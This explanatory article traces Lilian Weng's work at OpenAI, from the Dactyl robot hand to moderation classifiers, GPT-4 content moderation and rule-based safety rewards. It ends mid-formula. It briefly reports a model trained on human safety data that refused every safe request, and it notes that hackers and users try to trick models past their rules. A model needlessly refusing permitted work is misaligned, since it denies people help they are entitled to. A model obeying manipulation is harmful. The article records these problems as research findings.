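# Lilian Weng's career at OpenAI, from robotics to head of Safety Systems

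## Who is Lilian Weng, and what did OpenAI's robot hand project achieve?

Lilian Weng is an artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, from 2018 to 2024 and returned in 2026. Weng began in robotics, moved to language models, and then ran the team responsible for the safety of the models that OpenAI released. The main posts were:

- **February 2018 to 2020:** researcher on the robotics team
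- **From the start of 2021:** head of Applied AI Research, a team that worked on putting language models to practical use
- **2023 to November 2024:** head of Safety Systems, the team responsible for the safety of models as they go out and as people use them, and by 2024 also vice president of research and safety
- **From July 2026:** work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, as The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reported

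Before joining OpenAI, Weng earned a doctorate in complex systems and networks at Indiana University Bloomington, interned at Facebook, and worked at Dropbox and the lending company Affirm, according to The Org's *Lilian Weng*.

Lilian Weng probably joined OpenAI in 2018. The Org gives February 2018, and Rafieyan's *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI* also gives 2018. In OpenAI's *The power of continuous learning* (2022), Weng said she had spent two and a half years in robotics. Counted from February 2018, that period ends in August 2020, shortly before OpenAI closed its robotics programme, which *Bye Bye Bots* dates to that October. Some profiles, including Prometheus Root's *Lilian Weng*, give 2017 as her start. That date may come from the robot hand project, which began in May 2017 according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019).

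### Some basic terms

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next in a text. Christine Payne, an OpenAI researcher, explained the idea at a public evening event in 2019 where Weng also spoke (transcript in Girl Geek X, 2019). After "Hello, my name", a trained model should give "is" a very high probability. After "is", it should divide most of the probability among many names and give random verbs very little. Repeatedly picking a word according to these probabilities and adding it to the text produces whole paragraphs, but nothing in the procedure itself distinguishes useful paragraphs from hateful ones.

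Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. Brooke Chan, an engineer who spoke the same evening, compared it to dog training. A dog will eventually sit on its own, and a treat at that moment reinforces the habit. But a dog won't roll over by chance, so the trainer first rewards lying down and then leaning to one side. When software would almost never reach the final goal by chance, engineers also reward intermediate steps, which is called shaping the reward.

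Weng's management jobs between 2021 and 2024 were mainly in product safety rather than long-term alignment research, though the border between the two is blurred. Product safety covers the behavior of models that people can use now, such as whether a model writes threats on request and how often that happens in real use. Long-term alignment research is about how to make systems more capable than the people supervising them pursue what their makers intend, when the makers can no longer check the work. Product teams can study recent failures and fix them, while alignment researchers often have to work with weaker stand-ins for the systems that worry them.

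### How Dactyl worked

Weng's first job at OpenAI involved reinforcement learning but no language models. In July 2018 the robotics team presented Dactyl, a system for controlling a human-like robot hand. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. A person places a block on the palm, and the hand has to turn it to a target orientation. Once the block is close enough, the computer picks a new target. A run ends when the hand drops the block, takes too long over one target or reaches fifty targets.

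OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which had been on sale since 2005. It has 24 joints, compared with seven in a typical robot arm, and 20 motors that pull on tendons. Few people had used it because, according to Andrychowicz and colleagues, such a complex hand is hard to control.

Reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts, and a robot hand breaks long before that. In the 2019 talk, Weng argued against training many real robots in parallel because they are fragile and expensive to maintain, and a small change in a robot's condition can make the data useless. So the team trained only in simulation. Its computers generated about two years of simulated practice per hour, which Weng equated with using 17,000 physical robots.

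But the simulator was wrong in many ways. It turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand moves them by pulling tendons, and it treated the soft rubber fingertips as rigid. A policy (the trained network that chooses the hand's movements) can fit such errors and then fail on the real hand.

The team's remedy was domain randomization, which means varying a simulation's physics and appearance during training so that the learned policy also works in the real world. Across simulated runs, the block's size varied by up to 5% and friction by up to 30% in either direction, while the block's mass ranged from half to one and a half times the standard value. The simulator also delayed some movements, added noise to the sensor readings and gave the block small random pushes. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) explained that the aim was variety rather than realism. A policy that works in all these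 simulations has a fair chance of working in the real world, even without an accurate model of it.

To cope with all of them, the policy has to behave differently in each, but a single observation does not show how heavy a block is. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore gave the policy a memory, using a recurrent network whose internal state carries over from one moment to the next. This lets the policy adjust its later movements based on how the block responded to the first few pushes. Five seconds into a simulated run, the researchers could predict from the memory's contents alone whether the block was larger or smaller than average, with 80% accuracy.

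A separate network estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras, because a single view can be ambiguous or blocked. This network also learned only from simulated images, with random colours, lighting and camera positions. Its average error was about 5 degrees and 9 millimetres on real images, compared with under 3 degrees and about 3 millimetres on simulated ones. The team tracked the fingertips with a motion-capture rig of 16 cameras, so Dactyl never ran on ordinary cameras alone.

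About twelve times a second, the policy took in the positions of the fingertips and the block, plus the rotation still needed, then output changes to the joint angles.

### The reward in numbers

The reward is a case of the shaping that Chan described. At each step the policy earned the reduction in the angle between the block and its target:

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

Here $d_t$ and $d_{t+1}$ are the angles before and after the step, in radians. The policy received a further 5 for bringing the block within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target and lost 20 for dropping it.

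Suppose the block starts 1.6 radians from its target. A movement that reduces the angle to 1.5 adds 0.1 to the reward, and a slip back to 1.55 subtracts 0.05. These amounts always sum to the total reduction in angle, so reaching 0.38 radians gives 1.6 − 0.38 = 1.22, or 6.22 with the bonus. If the hand instead drops the block when 1.0 radian remains, the total is 0.6 − 20 = −19.4. One drop cancels the reward from about three targets, and because it also ends the run, the policy loses the chance to reach any more. The step-by-step rewards let the policy start learning before it has ever reached a target, while the penalty encourages careful handling.

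### Trials on the real hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran each version of the system ten times on the physical hand and counted how many targets it reached in a row. In simulation, the full version reached a median of 50 targets, the maximum.

| Version on the real hand | Median | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version, motion capture tracks the block | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| Full version, cameras track the block | 11.5 | 15.2 | 46 |
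| No randomization of physics | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| No randomization at all | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Policy without memory | 3.5 | 4.7 | 15 |

Without randomization, the system barely worked. That comparison is fairly reliable because the team alternated between the versions on the same hand, so wear and tear would affect them all. The evidence on memory is weaker because the researchers collected those runs at different times, and repairs in between often changed the hand, but the gap is still large. Even the full version was erratic, reaching anywhere from 1 to 50 targets in a single run. Randomization also slowed training, with the policy needing about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that took 3 years without it.

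### From the block to the Rubik's Cube

The 2018 result was fragile. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reported that when the team ran the same policy on its updated hand a year later, the median fell from 13 to 2. The researchers had tuned the randomization manually over months, and presumably the tuning no longer matched the equipment. They automated the tuning for the harder task of solving a Rubik's Cube.

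Automatic domain randomization starts from a single simulated world, with each physical quantity at its measured value. Sometimes the program sets one quantity, such as the cube's size, to the edge of its current range, picks random values for the others from within their ranges, and records how well the policy does. After enough tests at that edge, the program averages the scores. It moves the edge outwards by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and back in if the average is below a lower one. The task therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, around a true value of 9.8.

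The team measured the breadth of all $d$ ranges together as the average logarithm of their widths, where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the lower and upper edges of range $i$:

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L)$$

Success on the real hand rose with this number. On the old block task, a policy that trained for just under 14 days with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 targets. An otherwise identical policy that trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The policy that trained the longest, with the widest ranges, averaged 32.

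Akkaya and colleagues gave the hand a solved cube and had it carry out a scramble, which is as hard as undoing one and easier to set up. The sequence took 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. After months of training, the best policy got at least halfway in six of ten attempts and finished in two. The full test was severe, since almost every scramble needs fewer than 26 turns. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

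Both figures also depended on a modified cube with sensors inside, which reported the angles of its faces over Bluetooth. When the cameras also measured those angles, two attempts in ten got halfway and none finished.

### Did the hand "solve" the cube?

Within days, critics objected to the word "solving". *Cube Controversy* reports that they accused OpenAI of overstating what it had taught the robot. Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional program that involved no learning, had chosen the moves, while the neural networks located the cube and moved the fingers. In *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, Liang and Kurenkov set out to separate the progress from the publicity, which included a slickly produced video.

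Akkaya and colleagues were open about the division of labour. Early in the paper they name the solver and write that the key problem is "sensing and control, *not* finding the solution sequence". OpenAI's post for general readers also names Kociemba's algorithm, in the main text and in a footnote. The post is less clear about the sensors. The paper reports the runs with and without them side by side, but the post gives success rates of 60% and 20% without stating the number of trials or that the cube had sensors in those runs. Anyone who read only the post would have overestimated the camera system.

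Roboticists were divided too. Leslie Kaelbling said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* that she was "kind of amazed" by the 2018 work. A 2021 reader comment at The Robot Report, signed Oliver Brock, linked to videos of a robot doing similar in-hand manipulation without learning. A comment is weak evidence, but if the tasks are comparable, learning was only one way to achieve this kind of dexterity.

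Researchers working on robot manipulation have since moved away from training a separate policy for each object. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, are now openly available and need relatively little extra data to learn a new task. By late 2026, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were starting to do some robotic tasks competently, although they are not specialized robot controllers.

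### Weng's part in the work

According to the contribution statement in Akkaya and colleagues' paper, Weng worked mostly on vision. Weng was one of five people who developed the network that estimated the state of the cube from images, and one of three, with Maciek Chociej and Peter Welinder, who applied automatic domain randomization to it. Weng also contributed software for the robot platform and helped write the paper. Others developed the first version of automatic domain randomization and trained the control policy, and Wojciech Zaremba led the team. The publication database dblp lists another 2019 paper, by Chociej, Welinder and Weng alone, on the tool that rendered the simulated images. The 2018 paper has sixteen authors, including Weng, and no statement of their individual contributions.

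Vision was also a hard problem. The centre stickers of a Rubik's Cube look the same after a quarter-turn, so the team cut a corner off each one to make its rotation visible to the network. Randomization mattered as much for vision as for control. Without it, the network's estimate of the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With hand-set randomization, the error on real images fell to 8 degrees. The automatic version that Weng, Chociej and Welinder introduced brought a smaller gain, reducing the error in the angle of the top face from about 16 degrees to 14.

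Weng's 2019 talk, which went online two weeks before the Rubik's Cube announcement, was about the block. Weng presented the project as a small step towards general-purpose robots and did not claim to know exactly why the method worked. Some of the randomized images looked "totally unrealistic but somehow it worked very well", Weng told the audience. Performance dropped sharply without memory, which Weng took as a sign that memory matters for the transfer to the real hand, suggesting more cautiously that the policy might be using it to adapt. Girl Geek X's speaker profile, *Lilian Weng*, describes Weng's daily job as writing code, trying out ideas, reading papers and "hacking hardware".

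## How did Weng move from robots to making language models safer?

OpenAI gave up robotics research in October 2020, a year after the Rubik's Cube demonstration. The news came out only in 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the head of the team, mentioned it on a podcast. A company statement in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* then confirmed the date.

The main reason was a shortage of data. A language model gets broad abilities from pre-training on a huge body of existing text, before anyone trains it for a particular job. Robots had no such data, so the team had to generate Dactyl's in simulation. In the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?*, Zaremba said the team had once expected to get very far that way. By 2021 Zaremba believed that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points". Video might eventually give robots the broad abilities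 that text had given language models, but video models needed far more computing power and would be hard to run in real time. Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have kept going.

Commercial pressure may also have played a part, as VentureBeat suggested, although neither Zaremba nor the company gave it as a reason. Robotics is expensive, and by 2021 developers were using GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in more than 300 apps. OpenAI's job notice *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* shows that the company is hiring for robotics again.

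### Applied AI Research

OpenAI moved the robotics staff to other projects, and at the start of 2021 Weng took charge of Applied AI Research. At an OpenAI event for the experts who help train its models, the host introduced Weng as having "built and led" this work (OpenAI, 2024), so Weng probably founded the team.

In a farewell note in November 2024, Weng credited the team with the first versions of three services for developers: fine-tuning, embeddings and the Moderation endpoint, which checks text for unwanted content. Weng is the only source for the team's role in fine-tuning, which lets customers continue a model's training on their own examples.

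More evidence supports the other two. An embedding turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search engine can then find a page about "car repairs" for someone who typed "fix my vehicle". OpenAI announced its embeddings service in January 2022 in *Introducing text and code embeddings*. The research behind it, *Text and code embeddings by contrastive pre-training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues), lists Weng last of 25 authors, a position that often goes to a senior researcher. A later announcement, *New and improved embedding model* (Greene, Sanders and colleagues), lists her as one of only four authors. Neither list shows who did which part of the work.

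### What Weng said in December 2022

In the interview that OpenAI published in December 2022, Weng presented safety as the team's proudest work and named three projects on language models. The team had built tests of how readily a pre-trained model produces hateful, sexual or violent text. It had also drawn up a detailed taxonomy, or set of categories, of unwanted content and trained a model called a classifier to assign content to those categories. The third project, still under way, was on ways to make a model less likely to produce unsafe text. Weng gave no results for any of them, but a long technical paper describes the taxonomy and classifier.

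Weng also described work on DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. It produced only women when asked for a nurse and only white people when asked for a professor. Weng and the team designed a process for reducing this bias and another for having people evaluate how well it worked. Weng called the outcome "just a start".

This was probably the technique that OpenAI introduced in July 2022, although the announcement does not link it to Weng. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* said the technique applied when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it. That ratio alone does not show how often the images looked diverse, since a rise from 2% to 24% and one from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold.

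OpenAI applied the technique "at the system level", so the model's learned associations presumably stayed the same. In *No quick fix*, a report for NBC News, Traylor saw the company's efforts as a sign of deeper problems with AI systems. Safety work could even add to the bias. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, when the company filtered graphic and explicit pictures out of the training data, its models sometimes drew fewer women, and it had to correct for that too.

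The interviewer also asked which urgent challenge AI could solve for society. Weng instead named the most urgent challenges within AI itself, alignment and safety, which she said "may be the same issue about controllability or steerability". She argued that even an extremely powerful system creates less value than it could if people cannot efficiently tell it what they want and make sure it pursues those goals. She added that because models learn from huge datasets full of human flaws and biases, a misaligned model has not learned what to avoid.

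Zaremba had made a similar point on the podcast, suggesting that safety and capability might be the same thing because customers also want a model they can control. This argument explains why a company would invest in controllable models, but it does not address a system that understands its instructions and works against them. Weng's examples in the interview were all of models that learn bad behavior from data.

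### Sorting unwanted text

The classifier is the best-documented work of Weng's years in Applied AI Research. OpenAI first released the paper describing it, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in August 2022. The paper marks three of its eight authors, Todor Markov, Chong Zhang and Weng, as equal contributors, so Weng had a direct part in the research while also managing the team.

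The researchers began by deciding what to look for. They chose five categories and divided three of them by severity:

| Category | Unwanted, most severe first | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Content involving minors; acts that could be illegal in real life; other erotic content | Medical or sex education text |
| Hateful | Threats or calls for violence against a group; derogatory stereotypes | Neutral mentions of a group; hate speech quoted for comment |
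| Violence | Extremely graphic violence; threats or support for violence | Neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions or support | No separate level |
| Harassment | Text that could torment or annoy real people | No separate level |

The levels matter because calling for members of a group to be killed can have very different consequences from insulting them. The levels also left the people labelling the training examples with fewer borderline cases to disagree about. The finished classifier gives each text eight scores, one for each category and one for the most severe level of each of the first three.

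Context remained a problem because these rules count "I will kill you" as violence, even though a novelist may have a good reason to write it.

### Checking the labels

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and vague instructions lead to inconsistent labels. OpenAI therefore held regular sessions with the outside annotators to go over ambiguous cases, then added examples and sharper definitions to the instructions. Its own staff audited the labels.

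The raw rate of agreement between annotators and auditors would have been misleading. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled involved self-harm, so an annotator who never flagged self-harm would agree with a perfect auditor on that label 99.96% of the time while missing every case.

So for each category the auditors took ten texts that annotators had marked as unwanted and ten that the classifier thought were probably unwanted. The first ten expose false alarms, while the second help to reveal cases that the annotators missed. The auditors then calculated the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged texts that really are unwanted) with recall $R$ (the share of unwanted texts that get flagged):

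$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The careless annotator has a recall of zero and so gets no credit for all those safe texts.

To find the labelling errors that remained, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They audited a sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the texts with such a mismatch.

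### Finding rare cases

Rarity also makes it hard to collect examples. Suppose a team labels 2,000 prompts chosen at random. If 0.04% of prompts involve self-harm, the team will find 0.8 examples on average and has a 45% chance of finding none. To collect 100 examples, it would have to label about 250,000 prompts, nearly all of them harmless.

Active learning uses the current classifier to choose what people should label next. The researchers mask personal information in a large random batch of customer traffic, and the classifier scores the texts. The researchers then select some texts at random, so that the training data still reflects normal use, some because they scored high, and the rest because they scored near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain and a human label should improve it most. Annotators label the selected texts, the researchers retrain the classifier, and the cycle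 repeats.

To test this, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public sources and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 texts and chose about 2,000 for labelling, either with active learning or at random. The table gives the share of selected texts that belonged to each category.

| Category | Random | Active learning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 times |
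| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 times |
| Hateful with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 times |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 times |

Self-harm was somewhat more common in this traffic, at 0.09%, so a batch of 500,000 would contain about 450 cases. A random sample of 2,000 would include about two of them, while the active selection would include about 37. The classifier trained on the active selections also did better in every category. However, the method can miss harmful text that the classifier confidently scores as safe, because such text can enter the training data only through the random part of the selection.

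Active learning also needs a first classifier, and the researchers found few public examples of self-harm or graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write some. A template fixed the topic, and a program filled in random details such as the narrator, the time of the event and the quality of the spelling. This resembles the domain randomization Weng had worked with in robotics, where variety also made up for missing real data. But once the team had a large set of carefully labelled texts, adding many machine-written examples with unchecked labels made the classifier worse.

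Real customer traffic helped far more than synthetic examples. Markov and colleagues measured quality by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the classifier's threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect classifier scores 1. On self-harm in customer traffic, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086, but adding 60,000 labelled texts from customers raised it to 0.621.

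The researchers also tried to make the public data more useful by training the classifier to ignore differences between public and customer text. With public data alone, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once they added customer examples to the training set, the method barely raised the self-harm score and slightly lowered the score for hateful text.

### How good was the classifier?

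Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective API, a toxic-comment detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, and scored both on the same measure.

| Test set | Category | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Hateful | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's own | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| Jigsaw comments | Hate against a group | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| Jigsaw comments | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
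| Jigsaw comments | Threat | 0.749 | 0.614 |
| TweetEval (Twitter posts) | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

Each system tended to do best on data labelled according to its own maker's definitions. Perspective, for example, won four of the five Jigsaw categories. OpenAI's lead on its own test set is therefore weak evidence of general quality. Some of the category matches, including the one for threats, were also only approximate. The fairest comparisons are probably the hate tests from Twitter and Stormfront, because OpenAI had trained on neither. OpenAI's classifier led by a modest 0.05 and 0.03 on these tests, and the Stormfront test had only 478 texts. OpenAI also tested on customer traffic, the test that mattered most to the company, but outsiders could not repeat it because OpenAI could not share the data for privacy and legal reasons.

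The researchers reported several faults in the classifier. An early version labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, they wrote pairs of sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object, such as a black blanket. This reduced the problem, but the word "gay" could still raise the hate score. Deliberate misspellings and spaces between letters could also cause the classifier to make mistakes. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the classifier in those languages.

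The categories reflected a largely American context, and people from different backgrounds disagree about what is hateful. Markov and colleagues warned that settling these disagreements by majority vote can silence the groups that hate speech targets.

### The Moderation endpoint

OpenAI put the classifier to use on 10 August 2022, when Markov, Zhang and colleagues announced the Moderation endpoint in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. Developers send it text, and it assesses whether the text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. It did not cover harassment at first because that category needed more work. The service was free, but only for checking content from OpenAI's own models. Inworld, an early customer, used it to keep virtual characters' speech suitable for their audiences.

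The 2022 scores are now out of date. In September 2024, when Weng was vice president of research and safety, OpenAI introduced a new moderation model built on GPT-4o, which checks images as well as text and handles languages other than English much better. Both versions use a fixed set of categories, so a company with different rules needs another tool. OpenAI later developed models that apply a written policy directly.

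## What did Weng say Safety Systems was for, and how did its methods work?

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked Weng to rethink its safety systems and bring the work together under one team, according to her farewell note of November 2024. The new team, Safety Systems, worked only on safety, whereas Applied AI Research had built its classifier alongside commercial services such as fine-tuning.

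Weng was head of Safety Systems by August 2023. That December, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), OpenAI stopped looking for a successor to Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, who had stepped down in July. It replaced the trust and safety team with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, and made Safety Systems responsible for deploying models safely. Weng's team already existed, so this change probably enlarged it.

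### The mission

In a 2024 job notice, OpenAI wrote that Safety Systems did "various safety work to ensure our best models can be safely deployed" and was "at the forefront of OpenAI's mission to build and deploy safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). OpenAI also wanted to "learn from deployment", so the team expected to discover some problems only after release.

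The notice was for Model Safety Research, a group within Safety Systems. Its researchers were to find ways to enforce detailed safety policies without making models less helpful or capable. They also worked on resistance to attackers, on privacy and security, and on making models trustworthy in safety-critical settings. OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Model Safety*, which was online later that year, included putting new methods into the company's core model training among the duties, so the team helped shape models as well as check finished ones.

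In a notice published after Weng left, OpenAI said its engineers filter the data before training, evaluate the trained model, add safeguards at release and monitor the model in use.

Safety Systems' remit has since moved closer to long-term alignment. OpenAI's job listing *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, online in 2026, keeps the old mission sentence but adds research on detecting misalignment or "inner goals" in a model, and on human oversight of long-running tasks. OpenAI has also moved safety work into its research organisation, The Next Web reported when Weng's successor, Johannes Heidecke, left in 2026. The company argued that this would give safety staff a say in decisions about models from the start. Critics replied that a team inside research has less power to delay a product.

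### Weng's public statements

In August 2023 Weng told Semafor how OpenAI was using GPT-4 to enforce its content policies, and said she wanted other companies to moderate content in the same way. The weekend before, hackers at DEF CON, a security conference, had tried to trick ChatGPT and other models into breaking their rules. Weng admitted that OpenAI could not make a system "100% bullet-proof from the beginning", but said the team would learn from the mistakes the hackers found and that she was "pretty confident it will be good".

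This fits the policy of learning from deployment, which is reasonable when failures are visible and do limited harm but offers less protection against a failure that does serious damage the first time. Semafor contrasted Weng's confidence with the view of Frank Bajak, an Associated Press reporter, who argued that such models would be hard to ever bring under control. Bajak wrote that security had been an afterthought in their training and that people could easily manipulate them.

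Weng drew wider criticism for a more personal post on X on 26 September 2023, a day after OpenAI announced voice conversations for ChatGPT. She described an emotional talk with the chatbot about stress and work-life balance. She felt "heard & warm", The Hindu reported, and wrote, "Never tried therapy before but this is probably it?" She encouraged others to try it.

Critics objected that Weng was promoting ChatGPT as therapy without having experienced therapy. Cher Scarlett, a programmer and activist, replied that therapy is hard work and that "vibing to yourself" is not the same, according to an AFP report in Daily Sabah, *AI therapy* (2023). Others pointed to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding, named after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Weng answered the next day that people's experiences with AI models differ and that the post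 was her personal opinion.

AFP connected the episode to an experiment by researchers at MIT and Arizona State University. They gave more than 300 people a mental health chatbot, telling some that it was caring, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it was neutral. Those who expected a caring chatbot were far more likely to find it trustworthy. The experiment used ELIZA and GPT-3, so its results can't establish what happened in Weng's conversation. But they suggest that a recommendation from a safety manager at the company could influence how users judge the product.

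Weng gave *Invited Talk 1* (2024) at a workshop on reliable and responsible models at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Later that year, shortly before leaving OpenAI, she gave a talk in Chinese for a general audience, which the video site Bilibili broadcast, according to tech360.tv.

The fullest English account of Weng's AI safety talk is DataFunTalk's condensed version, *OpenAI VP Lilian Weng Departs and Shares Full AI Safety Talk Transcript*. Weng told the audience that AI safety was everyone's responsibility, not only researchers'. She warned that a model can learn bias from its data, such as medical records that represent one sex better than the other. She also explained reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Like Brooke Chan in 2019, Weng compared the method to training a dog.

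Weng also compared alignment to the headband that tightens to control Sun Wukong, the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*. The headband restrains a powerful being with aims of his own, whereas Weng's examples in the 2022 interview had all been of models that pick up faults from data.

### Moderation with GPT-4

To change a definition in the 2022 classifier, the team needed people to relabel examples and then had to retrain the classifier. With GPT-4, the team could instead supply a written policy along with the text to be judged. Weng told Semafor that GPT-3 had not been powerful enough to apply a policy this way reliably, and that the ability had appeared in GPT-4 about a year earlier, before its public release.

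OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), by Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone, sets out the procedure:

1. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples according to it.
2. GPT-4 receives the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the disagreements and ask GPT-4 to give reasons for its labels.
4. They clarify the rule and have GPT-4 label the examples again, repeating the cycle until they are satisfied.

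Suppose a forum bans "advice on breaking into property", and a test post reads, "I've lost the key to my shed. How do I get the padlock off?" The expert labels the post acceptable, but GPT-4 labels it a violation. The explanation GPT-4 generates when prompted is that the post is a request for a way past a lock and the rule makes no exception for owners.

The expert had assumed such an exception without writing it down. The revised rule bans "advice on breaking into property that the person has no right to enter", and on the next pass GPT-4 accepts the post. But a burglar can also claim to have lost a key, so the expert might add a test post in which the writer asks how to open the padlock without waking the owner, and check that GPT-4 still flags it.

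Disagreement can therefore reveal a gap in the rule as well as a mistake by the model. Agreement proves less, because a rule that works on a few dozen examples may fail on posts nobody thought to include, and the reasons a language model gives for a label may not be what produced it.

GPT-4 is also expensive to run on every post. OpenAI suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model for large volumes of text. Like the 2022 classifier, the smaller model has a fixed policy, but it is easier to update because GPT-4 can produce the new labels.

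### How did GPT-4 compare with human moderators?

OpenAI found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but not as well as experienced ones, according to Semafor. Weng said the method cut policy development "from months to hours" and removed the need to recruit many moderators. The time saving is plausible, since nobody has to train moderators on a revised rule. Experts still have to write the rule, and OpenAI wanted people to handle difficult cases and check the results.

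Another argument for automation was that it could spare people distressing work. A Time investigation had found that OpenAI paid workers in Kenya to label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture, and some of them reported trauma. Semafor's writer also expected a model to be more consistent than people, who struggle to remember long policies and bring their own cultural assumptions. He cited a lawsuit against YouTube alleging that moderators in other countries had marked openly gay people's videos as sexual.

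But a model can be consistently wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 might have picked up biases in training, and a bias in a single model affects every post it judges. Bajak's doubts about manipulation also apply, because users can try to word their posts so that the model misjudges them.

OpenAI contrasted its GPT-4 moderation method with Constitutional AI, which its rival Anthropic introduced in 2022. In Constitutional AI, a model judges and revises answers using a short list of written principles, and developers train a chatbot on the results. OpenAI said that this relies mainly on the model's own sense of what is safe, whereas its own method lets each platform specify what it wants. That difference is real, but the methods also had different purposes, since Constitutional AI trains a chatbot to behave well and GPT-4 moderation sorts existing text. OpenAI also planned to borrow from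 Anthropic's approach by giving models a general description of harm and having them look for risks that no policy covered yet.

In October 2025 OpenAI released Safeguard, an open model that applies whatever written policy its user supplies. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan who worked on the release with the online safety organisation ROOST, called this "bring your own policy". An organisation can run the model itself to moderate its users' posts, without sending them to OpenAI.

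OpenAI has also developed classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect and interrupt violations in real time, according to *Research and releases*, its list from late 2026. Another project, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful conversations for safety evaluation. LASER has much in common with the active learning that Weng and colleagues used in 2022.

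### Why OpenAI developed rule-based rewards

Moderation can block a bad answer but does not teach a chatbot to give a better one. Developers usually do that with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same request, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

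*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes problems with human safety data. Some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is little use to someone in another country. The first model the researchers trained on human safety data refused every safe request in the test set. Annotators had ranked too few needless refusals as bad answers, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful replies. Although safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, the researchers had to correct them and train again.

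Rule-based rewards avoid this step. A language model grades each answer against written rules during training, and the grades become part of the reward. Tong Mu and Alec Helyar were the paper's lead authors, Heidecke was listed third, and Weng was listed last of the ten.

### From rules to a reward

Under the rules, the model should refuse a request for criminal advice plainly, with a brief apology. If someone asks about methods of self-harm, it should respond more sympathetically and recognise their distress, but still withhold the information. It should simply answer a safe request, such as translating or classifying a hateful sentence, even if the subject is sensitive.

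The researchers broke these policies into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's morals". Language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. Rules then rank combinations of these statements. When a user asks for criminal advice, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above an answer that contains the forbidden information.

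The grader is a language model that receives the request, the answer and one statement, and replies "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is used as a score between 0 and 1. The researchers used a grader with no safety training because it identified forbidden content more precisely. On answers that the researchers had labelled themselves, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

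A weighted sum of these numbers is added to the ordinary reward:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i$$

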